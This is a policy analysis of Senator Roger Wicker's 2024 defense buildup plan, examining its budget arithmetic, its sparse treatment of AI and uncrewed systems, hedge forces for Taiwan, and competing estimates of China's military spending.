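# Roger Wicker's 2024 "Peace Through Strength" defense plan and its treatment of AI

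## Wicker's case for spending 5 percent of GDP on defense

*21st Century Peace Through Strength: A Generational Investment in the U.S. Military* is a plan for a large American military buildup that Senator Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, published on 29 May 2024. Wicker was then the senior Republican on the Democratic-led Senate Armed Services Committee. He asked Congress to add $55 billion to the defense budget for fiscal 2025, which began in October 2024, and to keep raising the budget over five to seven years from about 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) to 5 percent. The plan is mostly about ships, aircraft, missiles, bases and nuclear weapons, and artificial intelligence comes up only a few times.

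Wicker timed the plan's release for when the committee was about to start work on the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law in which Congress sets defense policy and authorizes spending levels. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA explains that the Pentagon cannot spend authorized money until Congress also passes an appropriations law, although the authorized amounts have usually been a fair guide to the amounts later appropriated.

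Wicker's proposed $950 billion exceeded the defense spending caps Congress had set the year before. In June 2023 Congress passed the Fiscal Responsibility Act, which suspended the limit on federal borrowing and capped defense appropriations for two years. The caps were $886.35 billion for fiscal 2024 and $895.21 billion for fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions to the Fiscal Responsibility Act's Discretionary Spending Limits*, and exceeding them would trigger automatic cuts across the defense budget. On the day of the plan's release, Breaking Defense (2024) quoted Wicker as admitting that getting colleagues to break the caps would be "a hill to climb".

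### Four adversaries and two wars

Wicker's case rests on deterrence, which means convincing rivals that they would be worse off attacking than holding back. He thinks American forces have become too few and too old to convince them, and that this is making rivals bolder.

The rivals are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which Wicker calls an "axis of aggressors". In his account, China is by far the most serious of them, but the extent to which the four help each other is new. Iran has sent Russia more than 3,700 drones and is working with it on a factory to make more. North Korea has supplied over three million artillery shells, according to the South Korean defense chief. China supplied about 90 percent of Russia's microelectronics in 2023. Three weeks after the plan came out, Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un signed a defense pact in Pyongyang, which Wicker cited in the Senate speech *National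 Security* (2024) as another example of this cooperation.

Much of this evidence concerns a single war, in Ukraine. Countries that sell shells to Russia are not necessarily planning to fight alongside it. Wicker's closest evidence of joint planning is testimony from Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, that China and Russia had exercised together in relation to Taiwan for the first time. But his argument does not require a pact, since he writes of aggression that could be planned or merely opportunistic. If a war over Taiwan tied up American ships and missiles, Russia or North Korea might see its best chance in decades and act without consulting Beijing.

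The Pentagon was then planning for such contingencies under its October 2022 National Defense Strategy, which ranks threats and sets the size of the force to plan for. Wicker says the strategy ignored simultaneous wars and played down Russia, Iran and North Korea. He also says it did not plan for a long war, in which factories matter as much as existing forces, and included no realistic budget.

Wicker overstates his case on simultaneous wars. The Department of Defense's *2022 National Defense Strategy* discusses deterring "opportunistic aggression elsewhere" while the United States fights a major war. The department planned to do this with help from allies, nuclear weapons, and forces the main war would not fully occupy, such as cyber and space units. So the planners had considered a second aggressor and decided against building a second war-winning force to meet it. The United States Studies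 Centre's *What is in Trump's new national defense strategy* traces the assumption of one major-power war at a time to the 2018 strategy, from Donald Trump's first term, so the idea did not originate with Democrats.

The remaining disagreement is over whether those substitutes would work. Wicker thinks allies are much better at helping to deter a war than at helping to fight one, and points to how little most European partners could contribute against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. He concedes that there has been little work to quantify what allies would add in wartime, so his own judgment rests on what he calls a cursory overview.

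Wicker instead proposes a two-war standard, under which the military would be large enough to defeat China, including its threat to American territory, and a second aggressor, while still deterring the others. He takes this standard from the 2023 report of the Strategic Posture Commission, a bipartisan panel that Congress set up to review nuclear deterrence. Since a force of that size would take years to build, he wants specialized "hedge forces" in the meantime for particular hard contingencies that the general-purpose military may not fully cover.

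The Trump administration has since officially accepted Wicker's diagnosis but not his remedy. Its January 2026 strategy has a section on the "simultaneity problem", as McBrien noted in *Trump Administration Releases 2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), but its main answer is to hand more of the work to allies, with Europe taking on Russia. According to *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, a conventional war with Russia or North Korea is not a major driver of American force size in the new strategy. The Reagan Foundation's *Simultaneity* says this shift has the right goal but the wrong timeline. The concern, which is close to Wicker's about 2022, is that allies may become strong enough only after the danger arrives.

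### Why flat budgets buy less

Wicker says that, apart from the cost of a larger force, even the existing one is getting more expensive to keep because of what he calls a "death spiral". The Navy and Air Force did not buy enough ships and aircraft to replace those they were retiring, while the number of missions grew. The remaining equipment is used more heavily and deployed for longer, which leaves less time for maintenance. Poor maintenance keeps some ships in the yard, so others stay out longer to cover for them and wear out too. Repairs then use up money that could have bought replacements.

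Submarines are his clearest example. The United States built four attack submarines a year during the 1980s buildup, and it now retires more each year than it can build. The military also has a backlog of more than $180 billion in building repairs. Military and civilian compensation has risen faster than inflation and takes up a growing share of the Pentagon's budget, now 40 to 45 percent.

This is why he treats a budget that only keeps up with inflation as a cut in practice. The fiscal 2025 cap allowed even less, rising 1 percent from the year before, which was a 1 percent fall after inflation according to CSIS's *What the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 Means for Defense Spending*.

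The mechanism seems sound to me, but it supports more than one policy. The Pentagon could also break the spiral by giving the forces less to do. According to CSIS's *Force Structure in the National Defense Strategy*, the 2022 strategy leans that way, toward smaller forces and fewer deployments abroad. Wicker rejects this because he thinks deterrence depends on a visible presence. His plan would even add to the upkeep of old equipment temporarily, by spending $819 million in fiscal 2025 to keep F-22 and F-15E fighters that the Air Force wants to retire.

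### The Reagan precedent

Wicker models his plan on Ronald Reagan's buildup. Through the 1980s, he writes, the Pentagon had three dollars for procurement (buying finished equipment) for every dollar for research and development. Procurement spending over the decade ran more than $400 billion above its 20-year average. Jimmy Carter's administration had paid for the early work on new technologies in the late 1970s, and Reagan's then bought the results in bulk. Wicker's examples from the period include the F-117 stealth aircraft and GPS, which offset the Soviet advantage in numbers.

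Wicker believes the Pentagon is in the same position as at the end of the Carter years, with promising technologies in development but too little money to produce them in quantity. He insists that the technologies are of no use until it does. This comparison explains why he wants a surge in buying and not just more research. He also treats the Reagan years as a political model, stressing in a floor speech the week after the plan's release, published by his office, that a bipartisan Congress had joined Reagan in the effort.

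Wicker also bases the 5 percent figure on this comparison. He observes that the United States spent 5 to 6 percent of GDP on defense in the Cold War, when it faced only the Soviet Union, and that it now faces four adversaries. He does not estimate the cost of a two-war force as a share of GDP, and he gives no year-by-year budget. Share of GDP is a reasonable measure of national effort but a weak measure of how much force the country needs, because the American economy is more than twice as large as in the 1980s after inflation, so the same share buys far more. Wicker could answer that people and equipment cost more now, and that China is a richer rival than the Soviet Union was, but neither point justifies 5 percent in particular.

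Wicker describes $895 billion as about 3 percent of GDP in 2024, though it is the cap for fiscal 2025, a small difference. That implies an economy of roughly $29.8 trillion, 5 percent of which is about $1.5 trillion. Had the target applied in 2024, the country would have spent some $600 billion more that year. The $950 billion he requested for fiscal 2025 is about 3.2 percent of the same economy, so it provides less than a tenth of the increase needed to reach 5 percent. To go from 3 to 5 percent in five to seven years, defense spending would have to outgrow the economy by roughly 8 to 11 percent every year.

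Wicker wrote of the 5 percent level that "we do not need to spend this much indefinitely" in *America's Military Is Not Prepared for War — or Peace* (2024), an op-ed published with the plan. He expects a burst of buying to equip the military for two or three decades, followed by a peace dividend like that of the 1990s. However, he gives no date or condition for reducing spending, and the peace dividend after Reagan's buildup came partly because the Soviet Union collapsed.

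He also ties the spending to Pentagon reform. He wants a new civilian personnel system with faster hiring and more accountability, quicker weapons development, and a share of contracts reserved for mid-sized companies, so that a few giant contractors face more competition. He claims that healthier budgets lead to better management, and he has some evidence for this, though not much. The Marine Corps passed a full audit in early 2024, and the Pentagon has made more use of multiyear contracts, which save 5 to 15 percent on each order. Both came after several years of rising budgets, though he considers those budgets too small.

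### What the money would buy

The buildup is mostly conventional. Wicker wants a Navy of 357 ships by 2035 and at least 340 more fighters than the Air Force plans to buy over five years. He would run most munitions lines at full capacity and open second lines for similar weapons. He would also spread out and harden bases in the western Pacific, and build more nuclear-armed submarines than the 12 now planned. About $11.7 billion of the $55 billion on his first-year list, a little over a fifth, would go to the services' building repairs and military construction. The list's largest single item is $3.45 billion for the upkeep of Air Force facilities.

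The list also includes drones and robotic boats. These are uncrewed, meaning nobody is aboard, but most still depend on a link to a human operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) calls that link their critical weakness, since jamming it can disable them. An autonomous system, by contrast, can carry out a task without step-by-step human direction. The Pentagon defines autonomy in weapons by the human's role, not by how advanced the technology is, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets with no further human action after someone switches it on, while a guided missile that homes in on a target a person chose is only semi-autonomous.

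An AI-enabled system uses techniques such as machine learning for tasks like recognizing a target or planning a route. It doesn't have to be a vehicle, since a program that picks out targets in satellite images may run on a server far from any fighting. A remotely steered boat may contain no AI.

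## What the plan says about AI and uncrewed systems, and what it would spend

Wicker uses the words "artificial intelligence" once in the plan's prose, in the chapter on Cyber Command, where he says that breakthroughs in AI research make cyber conflict more complex. He does not explain how, and the recommendations around that sentence are about staff, hiring powers and research money.

The plan is nearly 50 pages long and brings up AI in just four other places. The itemized list at the back labels two small pilot projects "AI." The space chapter lists machine learning among the things that commercial satellite companies are improving quickly and that the Space Force should use. In the Middle East chapter, Wicker recommends the Maven Smart System for sharing intelligence with partners, without mentioning that it is AI software.

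Wicker also omits AI where one would expect it, in the executive summary's examples of emerging technologies in which the United States must lead. The examples are quantum computing, 5G, autonomy, additive manufacturing and advanced aircraft. The summary released with the plan, the Office of Senator Roger Wicker's *Senator Wicker Unveils Major Defense Investment Plan* (2024), covers uncrewed vessels, uncrewed jets and defenses against drones, but not AI. The later *Wicker's 2026 Armed Services Priorities* does include AI, listing it with small drones, unmanned ships and cheap munitions as systems that will dominate this century's wars.

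The word count understates AI's place in the plan because much military AI is part of programs with other names. Several of the machines and networks Wicker wants depend on AI.

### Uncrewed boats, aircraft and vehicles

Wicker gives the most detail on the Navy, which he thinks has been too slow to adopt uncrewed vessels. He blames poor program choices and a failure to accept what commercial technology can already do. He wants the Navy to move beyond mine hunting, the most mature use of these vessels.

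Wicker would start with large numbers of small armed boats, with hardware and software from several makers. The boats would need long-range communications that are hard to jam. They would also need enough autonomy to keep operating as a swarm if their communications are jammed anyway, coordinating among themselves without an operator steering each one. The Pentagon was already looking for something similar. Breaking Defense (2024) reported in January that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, wanted cheap interceptor boats that could loiter in an assigned area and then sprint after a fleeing vessel. The boats would have to work in groups and adjust to the target's maneuvers.

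Medium uncrewed boats are less than 200 feet long and displace under 500 tons, according to USNI News' *Report to Congress on Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2024). Wicker wanted the Navy to buy them in large numbers for electronic warfare, such as jamming enemy radars, and for carrying missiles in containers. His proposal went well beyond the Navy's plans, which were to fit the boats first with surveillance, targeting and information equipment. The Navy's fiscal 2025 budget scheduled no purchases of operational medium boats through 2029.

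Wicker is more cautious about the large boats, which could carry 16 to 32 missile tubes each, and asks only for continued work on the technology. His caution seems right, but the reasons for it also apply to the medium boats. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) recounts that, in both programs, Congress worried about whether the engines could survive ocean crossings and whether the software was mature enough to run a ship. The Navy merged the two programs in 2025, then dropped the merged program in March 2026 and set up a "marketplace" for production-ready medium boats, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy nixes MASC program, unveils new MUSV 'marketplace' amid Golden Fleet push* (2026). The marketplace is closer to Wicker's advice about commercial technology, though the boats are still unproven. In May 2026 the Navy picked seven companies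 for trials at sea (U.S. Navy, 2026).

The largest underwater craft is the Orca, an uncrewed submarine about the size of a subway car. The Navy wants it for jobs such as secretly laying mines that release torpedoes at passing submarines. The Navy bought five prototypes in fiscal 2019, but contractor and supplier problems delayed them, according to USNI News. Wicker wants a quick competition between extra-large designs before the Navy commits to a production run. He also wants more of the small craft that the Navy's Task Force 59 had tested for watching sea traffic. These share data through a mesh network, and some can travel on and below the surface. Existing vessels could serve as uncrewed motherships after conversion.

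The main aircraft proposal concerns Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that would fly alongside crewed fighters. They could attack aircraft or ground targets, jam radars, or scout. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), the Air Force says that AI-driven software would let them work with human pilots and take direction from them, and that their price would be about a third of a crewed fighter's. One preparatory project put AI into three converted F-16s, partly to teach pilots how autonomous software behaves.

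Wicker criticizes the Air Force for capping CCA at 1,000 aircraft and taking only two of five competing companies into development, which he attributes largely to a lack of money. He wants a bigger requirement, more vendors, and a version for defending American airspace in the early 2030s, which would free crewed fighters for other work.

Wicker somewhat overstates the limits he objects to. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, had called 1,000 collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) a "planning assumption", based on pairing two with each of 500 advanced fighters. The three losing companies could still compete for production contracts. The U.S. Air Force announced the first production contracts in June 2026, along with a separate competition among six suppliers of the autonomy software. Wicker had asked for several software providers for small boats, but for CCAs he wrote only of vendors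 in general.

CCAs would supplement crewed aircraft. Wicker writes that "no amount of advanced capabilities can substitute for traditional air power", and he wants the Air Force to buy as many of its next crewed fighters as planned, even with CCAs in service.

Wicker wants the Army to have more short- and medium-range reconnaissance drones. He also wants vehicles that let crewed and uncrewed units work as teams, including a robotic combat vehicle and a small robotic equipment carrier. For resupply, he calls for autonomous drones and the Marine Corps' Autonomous Low Profile Vessel, a low-riding boat the Marines were testing to deliver cruise missiles to their units.

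Except for the swarming boats and resupply craft, Wicker rarely says how much these machines should do without an operator, so the Navy could carry out much of this part of the plan with remote control and little AI.

### Software that connects sensors and weapons

Wicker lists four capabilities that American forces need to operate effectively: munitions, air and missile defense, logistics under attack, and command-and-control software. The Pentagon calls its command-and-control effort Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. DefenseScoop (2024) describes it as a vision for networking the systems of every service and key international partners so that commanders get the right data faster.

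Command software is the only item on Wicker's list of four without its own section in the chapter on joint capabilities. The sections on the other three include production targets or specific purchases. Wicker discusses command software in the chapters on regional commands and services, usually in a sentence or two at a time.

The Joint Fires Network, for example, is a prototype for Indo-Pacific Command, which would run a war with China. It combines incoming threat information and shows all the services the same picture. Breaking Defense (2024) describes the underlying problem as matching each target to the best available weapon, whether a land-based missile, a jet, a submarine or a cyberattack. If a satellite finds a ship that three services could hit, a shared system helps them avoid all firing at it while another ship escapes. Wicker proposes $125 million for the network but never discusses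 it in the text. In the chapter on Indo-Pacific Command, he writes that its command system is not well designed for a Pacific war, and his remedy there is more generals, admirals and staff.

Wicker also wants more money for the Advanced Battle Management System, the Air Force's part of the joint effort to connect sensors and weapons. He calls it the Airborne Battle Management System. He thinks it has performed well under the office that runs it. That office has since also taken charge of the Joint Fires Network, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network*.

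Two of the other systems clearly use AI. One is TITAN, a mobile Army ground station that Wicker describes as a node for combining sensor data and providing tracking information. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN) Ground Station Prototype*, it uses AI and machine learning to quickly process data from space, aircraft and ground sensors. DefenseScoop reported that its output includes recommended targets for long-range weapons and that the program had moved into production.

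The other is Maven, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the Pentagon's flagship AI-enabled software platform. It draws on many data feeds, including one from software that recognizes targets automatically. The Pentagon signed a five-year, $480 million contract for it with the software company Palantir in May 2024, the month Wicker published his plan. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Central Command, which covers the Middle East, was among the five commands that would use it first. So Wicker's addition was to bring allies and partners in the region into the network, using Maven "or like capabilities". Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every American combatant command was using Maven by March 2026.

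Wicker wants satellites in several orbits to form a network that repairs itself and responds to attacks autonomously. Presumably the network would reroute traffic around a jammed or destroyed satellite. He does not specify a method, which might involve machine learning, though ordinary network software can also reroute traffic.

### What is in the $55 billion list

The list of proposed fiscal 2025 investments totals $55.06 billion, with figures given in thousands of dollars. Every item is in addition to what the Biden administration had requested. The table covers the items whose labels plainly concern AI, uncrewed systems, defenses against drones, or command and data-sharing networks.

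| Group | Lines counted, in millions of dollars | Total | Share of list |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pilots | Depots, shipyards and factories 11.5; contract administration 3 | $14.5 million | 0.03% |
| Uncrewed systems | Surface boats for experimentation 200; undersea vehicles for experimentation 150; more CCA vendors 150; large undersea vehicle 80; special operations uncrewed systems 75; Autonomous Low Profile Vessel 55; Army short-range reconnaissance drones 50; air-to-air weapons for the XQ-58A uncrewed jet 14.9; extra-large undersea vehicle competition 10 | $784.9 million | 1.4% |
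| Counter-drone defenses | Army 185; Central Command 125; Northern Command 100; Africa Command 75; special operations 75; Navy five-inch gun round 25 | $585 million | 1.1% |
| Command and data-sharing networks | Joint Fires Network 125; Indo-Pacific data sharing with partners 125; Central Command partner networks 75; Airborne Battle Management System 75 | $400 million | 0.7% |

The AI pilots get about one dollar in every 3,800. They are listed under Cyber Command, although neither has anything to do with cyber operations, and Wicker does not describe them in the text. A bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced two months later, U.S. Congress' *S. 4758* (2024), shows what such pilots might involve. It would have required the Pentagon to test whether AI software could improve workflow in its depots and shipyards and help review contracts. Rounds wanted to spend at least $35 million on this,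 more than twice Wicker's figure. Congress later enacted a pilot with the same two parts but no minimum spending, as recorded in ETO AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 237*.

The plan would spend much more on conventional items than on uncrewed systems. Wicker proposes $1.25 billion for new F-16s, a fighter that first flew in the 1970s. That is about 60 percent more than the total for all nine uncrewed lines. Keeping the older F-22s and F-15Es in service would also cost slightly more than that total, and building maintenance across the four services would cost ten times as much, at $7.98 billion. Two other emerging technologies, quantum computing research and 5G at military bases, would get $100 million each, about seven times the money for the AI pilots.

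These totals leave out any AI work that is not evident from the labels. The list has $2.95 billion in lines marked as classified, for the Air Force, space and missile defense. Some broader unclassified lines could also include AI or drones, such as $1.5 billion for "core Space Force capabilities" or $150 million for Marine logistics by air, land and sea. Counting all the classified money as AI, a generous assumption, would bring the four groups in the table to only about 8.6 percent of the list, though the broader lines could raise that figure.

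The additions look larger when compared with the programs' existing budgets. The administration had requested $557 million for CCA in fiscal 2025, so Wicker's $150 million would have raised that by 27 percent. The program was already due to grow to more than $3 billion a year by 2028, according to figures from the Congressional Research Service. His four naval items total $440 million, while the Navy had requested about $338 million in research money for its large and medium boats, the Orca and related undersea technology. The two sums do not cover exactly the same vessels, but his proposal was a big increase for this part of the Navy.

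The individual uncrewed items are less impressive. Wicker writes of buying medium boats at scale and rapidly scaling up small armed ones, but his list has only one line for surface boats, $200 million "for experimentation". The Navy expected its first large boat alone to cost nearly $500 million. About two-thirds of the uncrewed money goes to experiments, a competition, weapon integration and extra CCA vendors, and the Army's robotic vehicles have no line of their own. The list covers only the first year of a longer buildup, and many of the designs were not ready for mass production. Still, its uncrewed items hardly make the move to bulk buying that Wicker admires in the Reagan years.

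### The two "valleys of death"

Wicker says promising technology rarely reaches the forces in quantity because of two "valleys of death", gaps in which a technology that has come through one stage fails for lack of support in the next.

The first valley lies between a working prototype and production. A service that likes a prototype generally has to wait at least two years before adding the technology to an established program with its own budget. Congress makes this worse when it fails to pass a budget on time and instead funds the Pentagon through stopgap laws called continuing resolutions. These laws, along with tight rules on moving money between accounts, keep the Pentagon from quickly shifting funds to technology that works.

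The second valley lies between initial production and production at scale. Wicker blames the Pentagon's habit of adding requirements and insisting on more elaborate weapons than it needs, which makes them slower and more expensive to build. He thinks this valley matters more now because the wars in Ukraine and the Red Sea have shown the need for large numbers of affordable weapons.

His main remedy is the reserved share of contracts for mid-sized companies, modeled on the share of government research money already set aside for small businesses. He hopes it would push the Pentagon to give innovative firms production contracts. He would also expand the Office of Strategic Capital, which makes loans and loan guarantees to defense suppliers, with $250 million in the first year. Two funds for experiments and early purchases would get another $150 million between them. He also wants part of the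 acquisition system to become "time-based", an idea from the defense analysts Bill Greenwalt and Dan Patt. Roughly, this means the Pentagon would set a delivery date and field what works by then, instead of waiting until a weapon meets every requirement on a long list.

The time-based approach fits the second valley well, since a fixed date leaves less room to add requirements. Reserved contracts would help with both valleys, but Wicker does not say how large the reserved share should be. Loans seem weaker to me, because a company that borrows to build a drone factory can repay the loan only if someone orders the drones, and Wicker says these firms need procurement contracts to survive. He also proposes nothing in this chapter to change the continuing resolutions and transfer rules he blames for the first valley, although they are the part of the problem a senator is best placed to fix.

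The account also fits boats and interceptors better than AI. Copying finished software costs almost nothing, so the hard parts of spreading it through a military are getting access to data, connecting it to older systems and updating it often. The Pentagon has a separate acquisition process for software, which the Joint Fires Network now uses, but Wicker does not discuss it.

### What the plan leaves out

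Wicker does not discuss AI safety. He does not propose ways to test whether AI systems are reliable, protect them from enemy deception, or decide what a unit should do when one fails. These topics could have fit in the plan, which goes beyond spending to cover civil service rules, the appeals of dismissed employees and the location of a NATO agency.

Wicker also does not address human control over weapons, which matters for one of his own proposals. Small armed boats that keep working as a swarm under jamming may have no link to a person who could approve an attack. An operator could stay in charge by choosing the target before launch and leaving only navigation to the software, or the boats could hold fire when they lose contact. Wicker does not say which he has in mind.

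The Pentagon already had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Wicker may have taken that policy for granted, which was harder to do by 2026. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes a warning that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the directive's drafters had planned for.

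Finally, the plan does not discuss how the Chinese military uses AI or whether it is ahead of the United States, though it covers Chinese missiles, ships, nuclear weapons, satellites, cyber operations and military spending, in some cases with detailed figures. Wicker therefore never argues that America needs military AI because China is building it, an argument that could have supported a much larger AI budget than $14.5 million.

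## Whether AI and uncrewed systems help deter China

Wicker's case for uncrewed vessels depends heavily on timing. He expects the number of Navy ships and the number of missiles they can launch to be lowest in 2027, during what he considers the most dangerous period for a Chinese attack on Taiwan. He calls this period the "Davidson window", after Admiral Philip Davidson, who warned senators in 2021 that China might move against Taiwan within six years.

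In a podcast interview excerpted in his office's *Senator Wicker Joins National Security Shows to Discuss "Peace Through Strength" Plan* (2024), Wicker said that Xi Jinping wants to be ready to retake Taiwan by 2027. The date refers to Chinese readiness and is not a known invasion plan. *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, also uses 2027 as a planning date but describes a blockade or invasion as more likely after it. If so, weapons delivered after 2027 could still be useful.

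Wicker concedes that the Navy will struggle to add ships over the next five years, and his 357-ship fleet is a goal for 2035. In the meantime, he sees the biggest opportunities in repairing ships faster, building more logistics ships and starting to buy uncrewed vessels. Faster repairs would return existing ships to sea sooner, and shipbuilders have spare capacity for supply vessels even though the submarine and destroyer yards are strained. Uncrewed vessels would add sensors and weapons sooner than new destroyers could. His spending list has $1.08 billion for oilers, landing craft and support vessels, but only $440 million for the Navy's uncrewed craft.

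Wicker is just as cautious about uncrewed aircraft. He wants the Air Force's CCA jets to supplement the crewed fleet, not to replace the almost 1,000 aircraft, including nearly 400 fighters, that the service planned to retire in five years. But he also presents a larger CCA fleet as a way to keep the Air Force from shrinking again in later decades.

### Hedge forces

The clearest role for uncrewed systems around Taiwan comes from an idea Wicker borrowed from Bryan Clark and Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. They explain it in Defense One's *Use 'hedge forces' to break the Pentagon's force-structure death spiral* (2024). They think today's general-purpose ships and aircraft are good enough for all but a few crises, such as a sudden invasion of Taiwan. Wargames suggest that Taiwan's defenders would probably win, but with such heavy losses that American forces would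 be poorly prepared to face the next aggressor.

Hudson Institute's *Hedging Bets* (2024), according to a summary, proposes a separate force built only to counter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. It could be entirely uncrewed and act as a mobile minefield near Taiwan's coast. The drones would sink or disable some of the Chinese troop transports and slow down the others, so more American long-range missiles would hit them and fewer American crews would have to take risks. The deterrence would come from making Chinese commanders less sure of getting an army across. With this force assigned to stopping an invasion, the Pentagon could keep more of the troops, amphibious ships and aircraft that matter less around Taiwan but are essential elsewhere.

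A force like this needs good software to link its parts. Seapower (2025) describes a fleet with simpler ships and aircraft and more complex connections between them. Such a fleet would depend more on command software, and be more vulnerable to jamming, than a destroyer that finds and hits its own targets.

Wicker's strategy chapter quotes Clark and Patt's definition of a hedge force, but he never says which units should make one up, and his list has no line for one. He also leaves out their explanation of the "death spiral" that both he and they describe. Wicker blames it mainly on buying too few replacements, while Clark and Patt say the replacements have become so sophisticated that the Pentagon cannot afford to crew and maintain many of them. They say a bigger budget would treat "the symptoms, not the underlying disease". In a separate article, they argue that the Pentagon can no longer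 afford to expand as it did under Reagan if it buys today's multipurpose ships and planes. They would slow down new crewed programs, whereas Wicker would speed many of them up and add the drones as well.

### Whether this needs a 5 percent budget

Clark and Patt estimate that a hedge force would cost about as much to buy and own as two of the Navy's planned next-generation destroyers, or one next-generation attack submarine. Neither ship exists yet, so the estimate is rough. But even at $10 billion, the force would cost less than a fifth of Wicker's first-year increase, and under 2 percent of the roughly $600 billion that the 5 percent target would have added in 2024. Clark also said in the Washington Examiner's *Wicker plan to spend 5% of GDP on defense* that uncrewed systems could do a lot around the Taiwan Strait for relatively modest sums.

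The best reply is that a minefield cannot win the war alone. Something has to hit the ships it slows down, and the drones need bases or motherships within reach. Wicker wants another $7 billion to $10 billion a year for munitions factories and tens of billions over several years for Pacific bases. The drones would be less useful without this spending, which is much larger than their own cost but still far below 5 percent of GDP. To justify that figure, Wicker needs the second war and the replacement of aging fleets, and neither depends much on AI.

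### How much China spends

Wicker also argues for a bigger budget by pointing to China's. American planners in the Cold War judged their own effort against estimates of Soviet spending, and he thinks Washington should use estimates of Chinese spending the same way. He puts China's military spending at over $700 billion a year, most of it directed at the western Pacific. He attributes the figure to "many outside analyses" but cites two, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) and the Heritage Foundation, both conservative think tanks.

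Estimates of China's total military spending differ. AEI says China spends up to three times its published figure. The National Interest's *China's Military Is A Threat America Can't Ignore Anymore* estimates $711 billion for 2022, compared with an official $229 billion. The Heritage Foundation's *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget* reports estimates from $290 billion to $700 billion. The $700 billion figure comes from Senator Dan Sullivan, who attributed it to an internal government document.

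The most detailed rebuttal is *Estimating China's Defense Spending* by Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024), in the Texas National Security Review. They start from China's official 2024 budget of 1.67 trillion yuan, or $232 billion at the market exchange rate. Adding military costs outside that budget, such as paramilitary police, the coast guard, some pensions and extra research, brings the total to $333 billion. After adjusting for Chinese prices, they reach $471 billion.

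The price adjustment causes much of the disagreement. A yuan buys more in China than the exchange rate implies, because wages and many goods are cheaper there. World Bank surveys from 2017 put the rate that equalizes prices across the whole economy at 4.2 yuan to the dollar, when the market rate was about 6.8. But the rate for machinery and equipment was 9.3, partly because China imports so much advanced technology. A billion yuan therefore counts as about $238 million at the economy-wide rate and $108 million at the equipment rate. Some of the high estimates apply the economy-wide rate to everything, including fighter jets. Fravel and his coauthors use separate rates for personnel, operations and equipment.

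They also object to counting extra items for China but not for the United States. When they add American spending on veterans and homeland security, the US total is $1.23 trillion to $1.32 trillion, and China's is 36 to 38 percent of that. China's share is about the same without the additions on either side. Its official budget, adjusted for prices, is $321 billion, or 38 percent of the Pentagon's $846 billion. This second comparison avoids the possible objection that veterans' care, at $369 billion, does little to help fight a war.

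The equipment rate seems to be the weakest part of their estimate, because it covers machine tools, computers and vehicles in general, and China may well build warships more cheaply than that average suggests. They concede that using the market rate for equipment could be justified, which would raise the total. Still, their count of actual forces, based on 2022 data, is hard to reconcile with equal spending, since the US Navy had more than twice the tonnage of China's and about two and a half times as many vertical missile launch cells.

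The $700 billion figure is probably too high, which weakens Wicker's comparison with the Cold War. It doesn't weaken his worry about Taiwan, since China can concentrate its forces nearby while the United States spreads its own around the world. Fravel and colleagues agree that China can cause serious problems without catching up. They think the argument over total spending distracts from the question of what to buy, and they suggest reviewing expensive ships and aircraft given how well much cheaper drones have performed in Ukraine.

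### Whether the drones would work, and deter

The Pentagon began testing this approach before Wicker wrote his plan. In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks launched Replicator, which aimed to field thousands of "attritable" drones, cheap enough to lose. By late 2024, the Pentagon had awarded Replicator contracts to more than 30 companies, three-quarters of them outside the traditional defense industry, according to the Belfer Center. It had also added a second effort to counter enemy drones.

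The center supports the program but gives several reasons for doubt, starting with countermeasures. From late summer 2024, jamming and false GPS signals made drones less effective in Ukraine, and some Ukrainian units went back to steering theirs by wire. China has jammers, anti-aircraft guns and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. A drone that needs no link to an operator would be harder to jam, but the center judged that fully autonomous weapons fit for defending Taiwan were at least five years away. Developers had too little data on how Chinese forces operate, and the drones would have to run demanding AI models on limited onboard power.

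That means about 2030, counting from the end of 2024. AI has improved very quickly since then, so the software may be ready sooner. But better models alone do not solve the shortage of data on Chinese forces or remove the need for batteries and testing at sea.

The drones may also do less to deter a blockade, which the center considers China's most likely strategy. It expects American leaders, fearing escalation, to limit fully autonomous weapons in a blockade mainly to surveillance or smart mines. A hedge force built to stop an invasion would do less against coast guard ships turning away cargo.

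Finally, an American drone buildup could start an arms race that favors China, which has more industrial capacity, lower costs and a strong commercial drone industry. China might respond by building more drones and more defenses against American ones.

Clark and Patt have a fairly good answer on invasion. A minefield can work without stopping every ship, even if China destroys many of the drones. An invading army has to cross the strait in large, vulnerable transports, and attacking those may require less sophisticated software than hunting mobile missile launchers with a swarm. They point to the Black Sea, where Ukraine used uncrewed craft to keep a stronger navy out of some waters despite jamming. China's manufacturing capacity also matters less if each cheap boat threatens a far more expensive ship. China was expanding its forces before Replicator, and it is unclear whether American restraint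 would have slowed the arms race.

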